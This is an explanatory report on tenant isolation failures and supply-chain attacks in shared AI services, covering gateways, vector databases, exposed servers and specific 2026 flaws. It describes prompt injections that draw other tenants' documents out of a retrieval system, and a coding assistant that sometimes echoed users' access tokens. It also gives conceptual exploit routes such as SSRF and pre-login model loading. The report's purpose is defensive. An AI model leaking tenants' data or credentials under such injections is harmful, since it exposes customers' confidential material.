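# Access control bypass and software supply-chain compromise in multi-tenant AI services

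## How a shared AI service works and whom it must trust

A multi-tenant AI service uses the same machines, databases and stored keys to answer requests from many customers. Each customer, or tenant, is a person or organization whose data and settings the service must keep separate from those of other tenants. Two kinds of failure threaten such a service. In an access-control bypass, a caller reaches data or functions that the service should have refused. In a software supply-chain compromise, an attacker subverts a component or vendor that the service relies on and does harm through access the operator intentionally allowed.

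A hypothetical service answers employees' questions about their own company's documents. Its two tenants, A and B, are competing food importers, and each has uploaded its contracts, price lists and staff rules. The service uses a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes how an application sends the question to a coordinating program, which fetches relevant passages from a data store and passes them to the language model as context.

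The operator could have used dedicated deployment, setting up everything twice, once for A and once for B. AWS's *Tier-based isolation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, calls this a silo and gives the example of a provider that offers it as a premium tier. In the design of *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026), even the departments of a single company each get their own model instance and memory. In our invented example, the operator chose pooled deployment instead, so A and B use the same programs, database and model. Arceo and Narsing (2026), of the software company Red Hat, explain in *Securing the Agent* that providers pool because separate copies cost money for every customer, busy or not. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Cooldown Landmines* that pooling also lets one tenant use capacity that another leaves idle.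 But pooled tenants are no longer separated by having their own copies, so the operator relies on a series of software checks to keep them apart. Mixed designs, which AWS's *The bridge model* describes, share some layers and duplicate others.

### One question from tenant A

A buyer at A asks how much notice the company must give before ending a supplier contract. The web application, which has the login page, receives the question first and must authenticate her, meaning establish who she is. When she logged in with a credential (a password, key or token that gives its holder access), the login system issued her browser a signed token that names her and her company. The application verifies that token with every request. The service must then check authorization, which means deciding whether an identified caller may do a given thing to a given object, such as open a particular folder. If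 it authenticates callers but does not check authorization, any valid user of B can open A's folder.

Every later step depends on that token. Arceo and Narsing list a correct match between token and tenant as the first assumption of their design. If the login system assigns a user to the wrong company, every later check will enforce that mistake. The buyer can see none of this. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of web security, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, that the buyer deals only with a visible web application, while failures arise among the layers behind it.

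The next layer is the gateway, a program that passes requests to several model providers and usually holds the keys to all of them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that stores the providers' keys, manages users' roles, routes prompts and tracks costs. The buyer's question passes through the gateway twice. It goes first to an embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and makes it searchable. Later it goes, with documents attached, to the model that writes the answer. A and B have separate gateway keys. The gateway must check that each key is valid and covers the requested model, and it must prevent any tenant's key from opening the administrator's settings.

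Researchers at the security company Check Point found this last check inadequate in LiteLLM. According to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, users with minimal rights could reach the functions that control the gateway's core configuration, read files on the server and overwrite the administrator's credentials. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-35029 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw one number. Its severity score is 8.7 out of 10. Such scores normally come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage can follow. A second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, scored only 5.3, although it let users divert the gateway's requests, including provider keys, to their own server. An operator who ranked repairs by score alone would leave the second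 flaw for later, but a general score does not reflect how many tenants depend on the keys in a particular gateway, and here both A and B do. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9.

Tenant isolation means that one tenant cannot learn, change or disrupt what belongs to another. Disruption is easy to overlook. Gateways keep a record of model servers that have recently failed and avoid them for a short period, called the cooldown. In the version of LiteLLM that Gao and colleagues tested, all tenants shared this record. A burst of traffic from one tenant, within its own allowance, could put a server on the list, and the server stayed there after it had recovered. In five pairs of runs on the researchers' own installation, the gateway sent the other tenant's requests to a fallback in 54 of 60 cases after the server had recovered. With separate records for each tenant, this happened in 0 of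 60 cases, but the gateway wasted more attempts while a shared quota was exhausted. If the other tenant permits processing only in one region, a fallback in another region breaks that rule, even though the tenant gets its answer.

With the question now in numerical form, the service searches the document store. Search ranks by relevance, and relevance has nothing to do with ownership. B has supplier contracts too, and one of them may match the buyer's question better than anything A has uploaded. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for a safe search as

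{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the shared collection, d a document, q the question, u the user, θ a threshold and P the rule on who may read what. Without the second condition this is an ordinary search engine. To measure the difference they made up three tenants with 100 documents each and sent 300 probes in which a user of one tenant asked for another's material. Without the ownership rule, 98 to 100 percent of the probes returned at least one foreign passage. With the rule, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, texts written to talk a model out of its instructions. These drew out foreign passages in 62 to 80 percent of cases without the rule and never with it, since the search withheld the passages before the model could see them.

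The test used synthetic tenants whose topics overlapped by design, and software that the paper presents as its authors' own implementation. The high leak rate therefore shows that nothing other than the check prevents a leak in such a system, but it does not estimate how often real customers come across each other's files. The zero leak rate is more useful because it depends on where the check is placed and hardly at all on the choice of documents.

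In a pooled database, the rule usually relies on a label on each record that identifies its owner, which AWS's *SaaS partitioning models* calls a partitioning key. Arceo and Narsing found that if the database picks the best matches from everyone's documents and only then discards those that belong to other tenants, no data leaks but the answers get worse. The share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 passages to 0.002 in one of 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the label during the search.

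The service now joins the question to A's passages and sends the whole prompt to the inference server, the program that runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs). The server handles requests from many customers at once, so A's prompt may sit in the same memory as B's. The model does not distinguish between tenants and may repeat anything in its prompt, so the check on documents must come before this point. The remaining task is to keep outsiders from running code on the server. In November 2026 the hosting business NEAR AI failed to do this, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference program, and could have watched customers' requests in progress, including those in the company's confidential mode. That mode relies on hardware that shields data from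 the machine's operator, which did not help because the flaw was in software running inside the protected area.

Inference servers also keep a cache of intermediate results. When two prompts begin with the same words, the server can reuse the work it did for the first. Prompts from A and B both begin with the operator's standing instructions, so they can share cached work. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in AI tool connections, cites research on how this sharing can leak one customer's prompt to another. It recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant, and that every component, including the cache, check the token before returning anything. The company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) serves several departments from one GPU cluster and allows reuse across requests. It relies instead on barriers in the hardware, the network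 and the access rules, but barriers around a server cannot separate requests that share its cache.

The answer may depend on a contract's start date, which is stored only in A's purchasing system. The model can look it up through an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to AI assistants through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Such tools often run with the service's own credential, which may give access to both A's and B's records. The service must therefore identify the tenant from the login, never from the model. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) turns this into a design rule that no tool may accept an input that selects a tenant. A hotel-booking tool, for example, takes a status and a date range but no hotel number, so even an attacker who completely controls the model cannot use it to request another hotel's bookings. The rule works only if the server identifies the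 tenant correctly by itself.

Last, the service logs the question, the passages and the answer. Engineers use these logs to find faults, but in a pooled service the logs hold material from every tenant in one place, sometimes including credentials. The NEAR AI breach exposed two customers' keys in logs. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's developers saw the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes include a user's access token in a response. A gateway that logged responses could therefore store the token too. The service should remove credentials before it writes each entry, label the entry with its tenant, and restrict who can read the logs. The ownership rule in the document search does not protect them. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026)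 argue that leaks from logs, document stores and prompts each need their own defense.

### The software's own route into the service

The operator's staff wrote the web application. Most of the rest of the service came from elsewhere, and the operator had to trust someone at each stage of its delivery.

The gateway arrived as a package, a named and numbered bundle of code that others can install. The operator fetched it from a registry, a public server that distributes packages. The main registry for the Python programming language is the Python Package Index (PyPI). The installer also fetched the packages that the gateway needs, and those that they need in turn. Any of these dependencies may be flawed by accident, malicious from the start, or safe until someone hijacks it. The operator trusts everyone who can publish under any of those names, and trusts the registry to deliver what they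 published. Many operators are in this position. The security firm Socket, cited by Help Net Security, puts LiteLLM's weekly downloads at about 23 million. TechRadar notes that other platforms embed the gateway, so some operators may run it without having chosen it.

A project's build pipeline is the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its software to the registry. The operator trusts whoever can start the pipeline and approve its output. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that in October 2026 the project relaxed this rule for a few days so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. An attacker who held several engineers' tokens used two of them to trigger and approve one. Wang, who works for LiteLLM, adds that the attacker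 could have removed the rule anyway with the organization owner's stolen token.

Many operators download a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and start copies of it instead of installing the package themselves. They trust the builder of the image and whoever controls its tag, because a tag such as "latest" can be moved to a different image. Help Net Security reports that during the October incident, four LiteLLM tags, including "latest", delivered the harmful build for more than two and a half hours.

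The model file arrives in a similar way. An operator that runs an openly available model downloads its weights, the numbers that training produced, from whoever published them, often together with code that loads them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tampered weights, malicious add-ons and unsafe loading code among the dangers of this stage. The consequences range from hidden triggers in the model's behavior to an attacker running code on the server.

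Some dependencies are services rather than files. Suppose the invented operator rents extra capacity from an outside model host during busy hours. A's prompts, with passages from A's contracts, then travel to that host, and the operator trusts the host's staff, software and suppliers. In November 2026 attackers reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces at Notion, a document application, through a breach at the model host Fireworks AI, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. Many of the people who wrote those chats had presumably never heard of Fireworks. The same month, The Hacker News reported thefts at three more model hosts in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such hosts, removed 125 endpoints from the group it offers to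 customers who want no data retained. A host's promise not to retain data does not stop an intruder from copying prompts as they pass through.

### Where the two failures meet

Arceo and Narsing exclude a compromised server process from their guarantee. This is reasonable, since all their checks run inside that process, but it leaves out supply-chain compromises that also defeat access control. Suppose the invented operator updates its gateway to a harmful release. The login still works, the search still withholds B's contracts from A's buyer, and the tools still take their tenant from the login, but code inside the gateway can ignore these controls. It can read the provider keys and every prompt that A and B send to the model, including contract passages. It needs no bypass because it already runs with the gateway's rights over every tenant. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), of Tencent,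 write in *Securing the AI Agent* that a compromised gateway library can place malicious code "into the path of every request."

Help Net Security reports that the LiteLLM release of October 21, 2026 contained malicious code that collected cloud logins and keys for AI services and tried to extract the credentials stored in the gateway's own database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims is harder to establish because automated systems may download the same package many times, and no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach at the time of Martin's report.

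The release began with a failure of access control. In May, by Wang's account, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter the tool and found a token with the organization owner's rights over all of the project's code. The authentication check correctly accepted a valid key, though from the wrong holder. The failures were leaving the key active and giving an owner's token to a tool that only proposed code changes. The attacker then reached the build pipeline, and through it the gateways of other companies, where the attacker's code began to look for more keys.

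## Services that answer anyone without a login

The intruder who reached LiteLLM's build pipeline started with a leaked key, but a stranger can get into many AI services without one. Some developers shipped the program without a working login. In other cases, the operator left the login off or set it up wrongly, or a flaw lets callers bypass it even when it is on.

PraisonAI, an open-source program for running teams of AI agents, included an old server component with authentication off by default in versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure*. Anyone who could reach the component could start the operator's agents. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, has no login on its programming interface by default, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows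 Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). Chroma, a vector database that searches documents by meaning, also has no login by default. The security company UpGuard (2025) quotes Chroma's documentation, which leaves it to operators to enable authentication.

Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app that claims more than 50 million users, distinguished authenticated users from others, but it kept its data in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, with settings that let anyone become authenticated. A researcher told 404 Media that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Firebase's defaults made the mistake easy, so the platform's developers share the blame with the app's. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) likewise lists both missing authentication and an insecure default for the PraisonAI flaw.

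A login can fail even when it is switched on. In April 2026 LiteLLM's developers disclosed that anyone with a valid key, however limited, could run commands on the gateway's machine. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai then found a way to do this without a key, by combining the flaw with another in Starlette, the web framework through which LiteLLM receives requests. The fault was in the software rather than the operator's setup, so only new versions could fix it.

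All of these leave a service exposed, meaning that a stranger could get in, but it is exploited only if a stranger did. Internet surveys measure exposure. Evidence of exploitation comes from operators' own logs, from honeypots (decoy servers that researchers run to record attacks), and from the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports a recent addition to that catalogue, a flaw in a medical-imaging tool that let callers without a login write files anywhere on the server.

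### What the surveys counted

The largest recent survey comes from the security company Intruder. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes the method, and a shorter account in The Hacker News (2026) dates the survey to May 2026. Public logs list the host names on the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. Marr's team searched these logs for names beginning with "ai." or "llm." and for names that people give to popular AI tools. They found just over 2 million hosts, which ran about 1 million reachable services.

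That million is easy to misread. It covers whatever was running on hosts with AI-sounding names, whether or not the service had a login. Marr gives counts of missing logins for four programs:

| Program | Use | Reachable | No login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | runs models | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | builds AI workflows | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | builds AI workflows | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
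| Open WebUI | chat page for models | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

In total, roughly 1,800 of the 20,000 installations are open, and more than 90% of those are Ollama. The difference between Ollama and Open WebUI is more than a hundredfold, so a general statement that AI infrastructure is open to strangers would be misleading.

Even one installation without a login can expose every client of the company that runs it. One of the 92 open Flowise installations belonged to a company that ran chatbots for other businesses. It exposed the instructions behind each client's bot and listed the company's saved credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but Marr points out that an intruder could have extracted data through the bot's own tools, which held those credentials.

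Marr's team sent the word "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31 percent answered. Across these servers the team found 518 models that were connections to well-known commercial ones, so strangers could have used them at the owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. Marr saw little immediate danger to data because Ollama does not store messages. However, the flaw that The Hacker News reported the same month let strangers read the program's memory in versions before 0.17.1, and that memory may hold keys and the conversations of people using the server at that moment.

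Cyera, the company that found the memory flaw, estimated that it affected more than 300,000 Ollama servers, nearly sixty times as many as Marr's team reached. The Hacker News does not explain how Cyera counted, but a search by host name misses servers without a telling name, and many have only a numerical address. Marr also compares the 31 percent with the 18 percent that Cisco reported in September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. This follows only if the two surveys chose their servers in similar ways, which Marr does not show.

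Other errors inflate the count. Many of the chatbots that Marr's team could use were customer-support bots that their owners meant to be public. Some open servers are probably honeypots, or decoys. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, describes decoys that kept receiving the title question from strangers looking for free models. A survey that sent "Hello" to a convincing decoy would count it as a real exposed server. Neither Marr nor UpGuard describes removing decoys.

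In April 2025, UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases that anyone on the internet could reach. It asked each for its list of collections (named groups of documents), then requested the contents. Of these databases, 406 (35 percent) returned data, and the rest either refused or were empty. An empty database may also lack a login, so at least 35 percent had no login. That figure overstates the harm, because UpGuard judged that most of the 406 were simple experiments with little unique data. Only 32 percent of the open databases had five or more collections, although one had 4,315.

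The number of exposed databases is also a poor guide to how many people they affect. One of the 406 belonged to My Jedai, a Russian company with fewer than 15 employees that let customers build their own chatbots. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* reports that the database exposed personal data about people who make designs for Canva, a much larger company. My Jedai closed the database within a day of UpGuard's notice.

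### An open bucket at 302.ai

302.ai, run by a Hong Kong company, sells access to models from many developers through one account. It kept customers' material in a Microsoft Azure storage bucket that anyone could read. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* puts the contents at 17.6 million files and 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio took up nearly all the space. More than 144,000 chat logs made up under 1 percent of the files but held users' prompts, the models' replies and, in some cases, home addresses and birth dates. Some logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a manufacturer that used 302.ai, so the leak affected people who had probably never dealt with 302.ai.

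A login on 302.ai's website could not have prevented this, because visitors could go straight to the bucket at its own address. A service like the one A and B share also keeps uploaded contracts in storage behind the web application, and the operator has to restrict access to that storage separately.

Cybernews found the bucket on August 2, 2026, told the company on August 11, and saw on September 8 that the bucket was no longer open. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files, but an outsider normally cannot see who else has accessed an open bucket. The owner may have logs that show this, but TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the company did not reply to Cybernews. How long the bucket had been open before August is also unknown.

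Cybernews has argued that exposed data is usually stolen. According to Mint's *Twin AI data leaks expose over a billion personal KYC records*, its researchers said of an earlier leak at the identity-checking company IDMerit that criminals' automated crawlers download exposed data stores almost as soon as they appear. The researchers gave no measurements to support this and had no evidence of misuse at IDMerit. 302.ai was exposed for at least nine days, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it was exploited.

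### ChromaDB's late login check

CVE-2026-45829 is a flaw in the Python version of the server for ChromaDB, the software package for Chroma. It exists even when the operator has turned authentication on. Tonglet (2026) reported it for the security company HiddenLayer in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*.

To create a collection in ChromaDB, a client sends the server a request whose settings include the name of the embedding model to use. The server downloaded that model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and loaded it before checking the client's credentials. A safe server would first check who the client is and whether it may create collections.

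Loading a model before checking the caller's login is dangerous because a model can include its own code, and the caller's settings could allow that code to run during loading. A stranger could therefore name a model he had prepared, and his code would be running on the server by the time the server rejected him. To the operator, this would look like a failed request. The code could read anything the server could, including stored keys and every tenant's documents.

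Tonglet identifies two faults. The server checked the caller too late, and it let callers choose code for it to run. Correcting the order alone would still leave the second fault open to anyone with a valid login, and in a pooled database that includes every customer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), a record published in September, describes just such a flaw. A signed-in user with permission to update a collection can run code on the server in the same way. (Signed-in users can also reach too much without running any code, which is the next section's subject.)

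It is unclear how many operators were at risk. Tonglet found that 73 percent of the ChromaDB servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. Orca Security repeats the figure as the share running vulnerable versions. But since version 1.0.0 the standard container images have used a different server, written in Rust, which Tonglet says is not affected. Either server can have the same version number, so the share at risk may be much lower than 73 percent.

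The developers also gave operators little help. According to Orca, an independent researcher reported the flaw in November 2025, HiddenLayer began reporting it in February 2026, and repeated messages went unanswered. HiddenLayer published its findings in May. Version 1.5.9 had come out shortly before, but Orca could not say whether it fully fixed the flaw.

### Hours from disclosure to attack

Publishing a flaw lets operators defend against it but also helps attackers find it. Three cases from 2026 show how little time may pass between disclosure and attack. Developers disclosed a flaw in Langflow on March 17, and the first attempt to exploit it came within 20 hours, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026). An attacker took data from a decoy just before the 25-hour mark. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports a gap of 12 hours and 31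 minutes for LMDeploy, a program that serves models which read both images and text. The gap was less than four hours for PraisonAI in May, where the attack was simple because the flaw was a missing login.

The LMDeploy figure depends on which advisory date is used. Sysdig, a security company, counted from April 21, when the code-hosting site GitHub added the advisory to its main list. The project's own page had carried an advisory since April 18, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the April 21 listing, so it could not have recorded an attack between the two dates.

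All three measurements come from Sysdig, which sells attack-detection tools and has reason to publicize fast attacks. The accounts include no count of the AI flaws that attackers ignored, so they show that an operator can have less than a day before an attack, but not how often this happens. Sysdig also suggests that attackers now use language models to turn advisories into working attacks. The LMDeploy advisory was detailed enough for that, and no ready-made attack was public, but Sysdig has no direct evidence that the LMDeploy attacker used a model.

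Even with these doubts, the usual repair schedules look slow. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw disclosed in April, and gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix it. Sometimes a flaw becomes public before a fix exists. In October, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported one in LMCache, which stores reusable work for inference servers.

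### Whether a private network replaces a login

An operator may leave an internal database or model server without a login on purpose. UpGuard recalls that Elasticsearch, a widely used search database, once shipped that way on the principle that the web application in front of it should do the checking. The argument has three premises:

1. Only machines on the private network can reach the service.
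2. No outsider can make one of those machines send a request on the outsider's behalf.
3. Every person and program on the network may do everything that the service allows.

If all three are true, a login would turn away nobody who ought to be turned away.

Whether only machines on the private network can reach the service depends on settings that people change. Marr found open installations whose owners clearly thought they were internal. Outsiders can exploit the LMCache flaw only if the operator gives one of its components an address that other machines can reach. WotNot, a chatbot provider, loosened the access rules on a storage bucket for one purpose and never checked the result, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*. Surveys cannot show how often private networks fail in this way, because scans cannot detect the ones that work. Nothing warns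 the operator when a network opens, since a service without a login still works as before for its legitimate users.

In the LMDeploy attack, an outsider tried to send requests through a machine inside the operator's network. Customers of an image-reading model can give the server a picture's web address to fetch, and the vulnerable version did not check whether that address pointed into the operator's own network. In eight minutes the attacker sent ten requests, trying to reach a cloud service that hands out credentials, two databases and an administration page, among other things. This technique, called server-side request forgery, doesn't require a mistake in the network's settings, because the model server is already inside the network and customers are supposed to be able to reach it. The server was a decoy and no customer lost data, but the attacker was clearly looking for internal services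 that accept requests from other machines on the same network.

Sysdig also recommends that the operator restrict which machines the model server may contact. This would have stopped these requests, but it works only as long as someone keeps the list of permitted connections correct. Sysdig adds that internal databases must require authentication regardless.

Operators of a multi-tenant service cannot assume that everyone on its network may do everything, however the network is set up. If tenants A and B keep documents in one database, a request's network origin shows that it came from the web application but not which tenant it is for. The programs on the network are not equally trustworthy either. A harmful gateway release like LiteLLM's runs on the private network as soon as the operator installs it.

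A private network is still a valuable additional protection. Turning on ChromaDB's login did not stop Tonglet's attack, but blocking outside access to the port would have, and Tonglet recommends this for operators who must keep the Python server. A private network also protects a service during the hours before a fix is ready or installed. These are good reasons to add one, but they do little to justify omitting the login. Elasticsearch's developers eventually changed their default because so many of its databases had leaked.

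### The controls and their costs

Requiring a login by default would help operators who never read the documentation. Developers avoid doing so because a password adds a step for curious users who want to try a program, and UpGuard's survey suggests that most open Chroma databases belonged to such users. Each installation also needs its own password. Marr's team found projects whose setup examples contained a fixed one, which is the same for everyone who copies it. A new default doesn't change existing installations until their owners upgrade, and it doesn't protect a storage bucket that someone later makes public.

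Private networking is less convenient. Staff and outside partners need an approved route in, and a server that may contact only a few addresses can no longer fetch pictures from anywhere on the web, though the operator could ask customers to upload them instead. Amazon's cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address, and Sysdig considers enforcing the stricter version of that mechanism the most worthwhile measure. It is narrower than private networking and requires a token that a server tricked into fetching a picture cannot obtain.

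An authenticating gateway puts a login in front of programs that have none, so the operator doesn't have to change each program. The Hacker News relays advice to do this for Ollama. The gateway also concentrates risk because it holds the providers' keys, as the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws show. It protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a stranger can bypass it if the model server also accepts direct connections.

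Checking callers before reading the rest of their requests would have stopped strangers from carrying out the ChromaDB attack. The server may need part of a request, such as the fields that identify the database, to decide what the caller is authorized to do. It can verify the credential first, then read only those fields, and read the rest after authorizing the request. Tonglet also wants the server to discard the settings that let callers run a model's code. Customers whose models need such code would then have to ask the operator to install those models.

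Scanning one's own addresses from outside is the cheapest of these controls, and it could have caught the exposed buckets at 302.ai and WotNot if the operators had included their storage in the scan. Intruder and UpGuard both sell such scanning, so their surveys are also advertising, but the method Marr describes uses public records that an operator can search without either company. The main burden is having to repeat the scan. Marr's team sampled installations of one AI tool and found serious known flaws in over 90 percent of them. When the team looked again a week later, a new flaw had appeared overnight, and none of the installations had the fix.

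## Signed-in users who reach other customers' data

A customer of a pooled service has a legitimate login, but the service must still check her authorization at three levels. The object-level check determines whether she may open a particular contract. The function-level check determines whether she may perform an operation at all, such as deleting folders or adding users. The tenant-level check determines whether the contract or folder belongs to her own company.

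A valid login doesn't establish what a user may do or whose data they may reach. A warehouse clerk at customer A signs in the same way as the buyer, but he should see the staff rules and not the price lists, and only A's administrator should be able to add users. The administrator may also delete folders, but if the service checks only that she has that right, and not that the folder belongs to A, she can delete one of customer B's folders.

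The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the types of error that cause software flaws, has an entry for access control failures at the level of individual records, titled *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*. The key is the number or name that identifies a record, not a password. The copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, describes a system in which one user reaches another's record "by modifying the key value identifying the data."

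### One document, fetched three ways

The buyer opens A's contract with an olive oil supplier, which the database holds as document 4127. Her browser sends that number with her token, and the web application asks the database for the row where

`id = 4127`

The application has verified her token, but the query makes no use of it. Any signed-in user of B who sends the same number gets the same contract. A safer query has a second condition:

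`id = 4127 AND tenant = 'A'`

The application must take the tenant from the signed token, because a caller can write anything in the rest of a request. For B's user, the second condition becomes `tenant = 'B'`. No row meets both conditions, so he gets the same reply as for a number that doesn't exist and can't learn that there is a document 4127.

The programmer has to repeat this condition in every query that lists, searches, exports, changes or deletes documents. Leaving it out of one query causes no visible error, especially on a developer's machine where the database contains only one test company.

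Some databases can add the condition themselves. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, offers this as row-level security. The operator attaches a rule to the documents table that makes a row visible only if its tenant label matches the tenant of the current request. At the start of each request, the web application passes the tenant's identifier to the database. If a programmer writes the query for document 4127 without the tenant condition, the database still applies the rule and returns no rows to B's user.

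Row-level security can still fail to keep customer B out of customer A's data. PostgreSQL does not apply the rule to superusers, accounts with the right to bypass it or, by default, the account that owns the table. The rule therefore has no effect by default if the operator uses one account to create the tables and run the application. The operator must also turn the rule on for each table. If a developer later adds a table of contract summaries and forgets this step, B can read the summaries even though the contracts remain protected. Applications also reuse database connections, so if a tenant setting remains after a request ends, B's next query can run with A's access. Even when the rule works, it compares only tenants, so it does not distinguish between A's warehouse clerk and A's buyer.

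### WeKnora's unprotected tables

WeKnora, Tencent's open-source program for searching and questioning documents, leaked data because it did not filter every database table by tenant. WeKnora gives its AI agent a tool for querying the database. Before running a query, the program checked it against a list of eight tables the agent could read. It then added a condition limiting results to the user's tenant, but only for the five tables on a second list. GCVE's *WeKnora has Broken Access Control* (2026) lists the other three, which held messages, model settings and embeddings (numerical representations of the passages).

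Any signed-in tenant could ask the agent to read those tables and get every tenant's rows. The model settings included customers' keys for outside AI providers, so the damage could extend beyond WeKnora. Version 0.2.12 fixed the flaw in March 2026. WeKnora correctly took the tenant's identity from the login. The next section covers assistants that choose the tenant themselves.

The advisory rates the flaw high in severity, while OSV's *WeKnora* (2026) scores it 5.3 out of 10. The high rating assumes that an attacker needs no account, which contradicts the advisory's own text. The lower score assumes that an attacker needs an account but also that the attack is difficult, although it took only a single request to the agent.

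GitHub's advisory database published another WeKnora flaw the same day. According to OSV's *WeKnora has Unauthorized Cross‑Tenant Knowledge Base Cloning* (2026), any signed-in user who knew or guessed the ID of another tenant's knowledge base (a collection of uploaded documents) could copy it into their own account. A rule that checks each row's tenant label cannot protect the copied data, because the copied rows carry the copier's label.

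### Four flaws in Dify

Dify is an open-source platform on which companies build chatbots and other AI applications. Its developers also run a cloud version that many customers share and anyone can join for free. In *DifyTap*, Shani and Zaban (2026) described four flaws they found for Zafran Security, three of which let one customer of the cloud version affect another.

The most serious flaw in practice was CVE-2026-41947, in the feature that sends a record of an application's messages and replies to an outside monitoring service. The routes for setting this up checked that the caller had an account for Dify's console, where customers build and manage applications, but not that the application belonged to the caller's tenant. Anyone who signed up could therefore have the conversations of another customer's chatbot sent to their own monitoring account for as long as the setting stayed in place.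 They needed the chatbot's internal ID, which Dify supplied to everyone who opened the chatbot. Shani and Zaban write in their summary that the attack needed no authentication, but according to their detailed description it needed a console account. This hardly matters in the cloud version, where anyone can register, but on a company's private installation outsiders can use the flaw only if they can get an account.

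CVE-2026-41949 was a flaw in the preview of uploaded documents. Any console user with a file's ID could read its first 3,000 characters, even if another tenant had uploaded it. The program checked only that the file was a document.

CVE-2026-41950 could let Dify users read files uploaded by other users in the same tenant. Dify normally let a user open a file only if the user could see the conversation it belonged to, and then only through a signed link that expired after five minutes by default. But a user could also attach an existing file's ID to a new message, and Dify then checked only that the file belonged to the same tenant. If the chatbot could read files, it would reveal the contents. Shani and Zaban class this as a leak within one tenant, but it may be more serious than that suggests, because Dify treats a company that runs a public chatbot as one tenant, and the people who send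 the chatbot files can be strangers to each other.

The fourth vulnerability, CVE-2026-41948, was in the connection between Dify's main program and the internal service that runs plugins. That service relied on the main program to identify the tenant correctly. But the main program built its internal requests partly from text that the caller supplied, without restricting it, so a caller could direct a request to other internal functions or to another tenant's part of the service. Shani and Zaban score the vulnerability 9.4 and say that one of the two affected routes had no login check. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41948*, from Croatia's national incident response team, scores it 7.7 and says only signed-in users could exploit it. Both scores look high given that Shani and Zaban could reach mainly performance data. They worry more about the design, since any internal function that Dify adds later could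 also become reachable.

Shani and Zaban made their first report in December 2025. Dify released a partial fix, version 1.14.2, on May 19, 2026, and the full fix, 1.15.0, on June 25. But Rapid7 lists 1.14.0 as the fix for the file-attachment flaw, and SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* reports that 1.14.2 fixed all four flaws, though it also repeats Zafran's advice to block attacks on the plugin flaw at the firewall. Operators need 1.15.0 to get all the fixes. Shani and Zaban do not claim that anyone had used the flaws against customers.

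### The run of flaws in Open WebUI

Intruder's survey found that almost every Open WebUI installation required a login. The flaws that the project published in 2026 mostly concern what people could do after logging in. Open WebUI's *Security Policy* describes the program as single-tenant, meaning that each installation serves one organization, so the flaws mostly exposed colleagues to each other. The same missing checks would expose one customer's data to another if an operator put both on one installation.

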